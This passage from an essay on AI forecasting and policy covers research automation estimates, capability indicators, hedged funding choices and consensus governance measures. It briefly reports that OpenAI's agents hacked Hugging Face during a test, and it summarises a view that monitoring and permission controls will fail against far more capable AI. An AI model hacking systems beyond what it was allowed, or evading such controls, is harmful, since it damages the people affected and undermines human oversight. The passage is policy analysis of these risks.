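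Whether the research trigger has been met depends on what counts as research. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, which would pass 50 per cent easily. For research as a whole, a rough estimate can be made from METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with AI responsible for about 80 per cent of the increase. AI alone would then make research 1.8 times faster. If it did so by taking over a share f of the work and finishing it instantly, then 1/(1 − f) = 1.8, and f is about 44 per cent. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's confidence interval for the overall speed-up as roughly 1.3 to 3 times, which puts f anywhere from about 19 to 62 per cent. The formula also ignores time spent waiting for computation. Models remain weak at the parts of research that need judgement. In METR's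 November update, according to Newsroom America, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Outsiders can't make the estimate much more precise because Anthropic redacted parts of METR's report. Sarma and colleagues, who anticipated this difficulty, want companies to measure how much of their own research is automated, using a standard format, but note that no company wants to be the only one publishing such figures.

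Several of the report's other indicators moved a long way within months.

| Indicator | RAND's description, early 2026 | End of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about new problems | Well below experts on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath | Above 95% on ARC-AGI-2 and on FrontierMath's hardest level |
| AI research | AI boosts productivity, people set the direction | Faster progress at Anthropic, people still set the direction |
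| Economic value | Gains for some workers, none visible in national statistics | Still no clear effect in national statistics |
| Security | Limited ability to carry out complex operations alone | OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test |

Planners who relied on the descriptions from early 2026 should already have revised their assumptions about reasoning and security. Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a policy automatically, because people dispute what a threshold means once a model crosses it. Their own triggers would prompt only a reassessment. Even that would be an improvement, since by their account AI has passed one remarkable threshold after another without any dramatic change in policy.

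### Measures that both sides can accept

A measure can be worth funding even if it isn't the best choice under any single forecast. The worked example could include a programme C, which strengthens the computer security of hospitals and power grids and is worth 40 units if transformative AI arrives by either route and 12 if it doesn't. At p = 0.1 and q = 0.3, C is worth 22.4 units, slightly less than A's 23.5. If no successor is possible, C is worth 14.8, slightly less than B's 15. A funder who has no idea what q is would lose little by choosing C.

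People with very different forecasts have agreed on a list of such measures. In July 2025, a workshop brought together authors of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development, and of *AI as Normal Technology*. They spent two days looking for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, failed to find any. Their joint essay, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, supports:

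- requiring developers to disclose their safety measures, and getting information about incidents to the public quickly;
- independent audits during and after training, with legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers;
- technical expertise in government;
- keeping current AI out of autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons;
- research on alignment, along with safeguards that work even if alignment fails.

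Both groups also think wider use of AI can help defenders, including against cyberattacks. In a later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor say they want experts to use AI to look for weaknesses in schools, hospitals and power grids before attackers do. They also want rewards for reporting flaws to cover more than technology companies' products.

The two groups' agreement on policy has held up better than some of their forecasts. Both expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but OpenAI's October 2026 proofs, most of them from single prompts, have already proved them wrong about mathematics. This error doesn't weaken the case for independent audits, and audits are more urgent if progress is faster than both groups expected.

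In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that if governments wait to build capacity until the risks and benefits are unmistakable, it will probably be too late for a proportionate response. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open whatever course AGI takes, rather than trying to win a race or slow one down. Members of Congress and security experts at a meeting reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) broadly agreed that the risks could be significant even though the timing is uncertain.

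Agreement has produced little law. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2026 that they had yet to see concrete federal action even on audits and transparency. Independent evaluation does happen, and METR has investigated the Hugging Face incident and the pace of research at Anthropic. But agreement in principle does not settle how much an evaluator may publish when a company says the evidence would help its competitors.

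### Where they must still disagree

The shared list includes little on what to do if AI begins to improve itself quickly. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that this will begin within 2 to 10 years and make most present limits on AI irrelevant. Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation of METR's findings puts full self-improvement less than a year away. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI would have to learn from long use in the real world, which would limit its speed. They accept that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself.

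This leads to different views about safeguards. Narayanan and Kapoor expect monitoring, restricted permissions and similar controls to remain useful as AI improves. *AI 2027* predicts that these controls will fail against systems much more capable than people, so in its view alignment has to work. A funder can pay for research on both controls and alignment, but the two views would lead to very different divisions of the money.

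Some choices can't be hedged. A company either publishes a model's weights or keeps them, and nobody can recall every copy once they are published. Someone who expects dangerous systems soon will see a reason to wait, while someone who expects normal technology will worry that waiting leaves hospitals and small companies without a useful defence. Slowing AI down raises the same problem on a larger scale. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Musk now support calls for a slowdown, perhaps for selfish reasons. Their motives matter less than whether transformative AI is close. If it is, a delay could give people time to make it safe, but if it isn't, a delay mostly postpones ordinary benefits and protects the companies already ahead.
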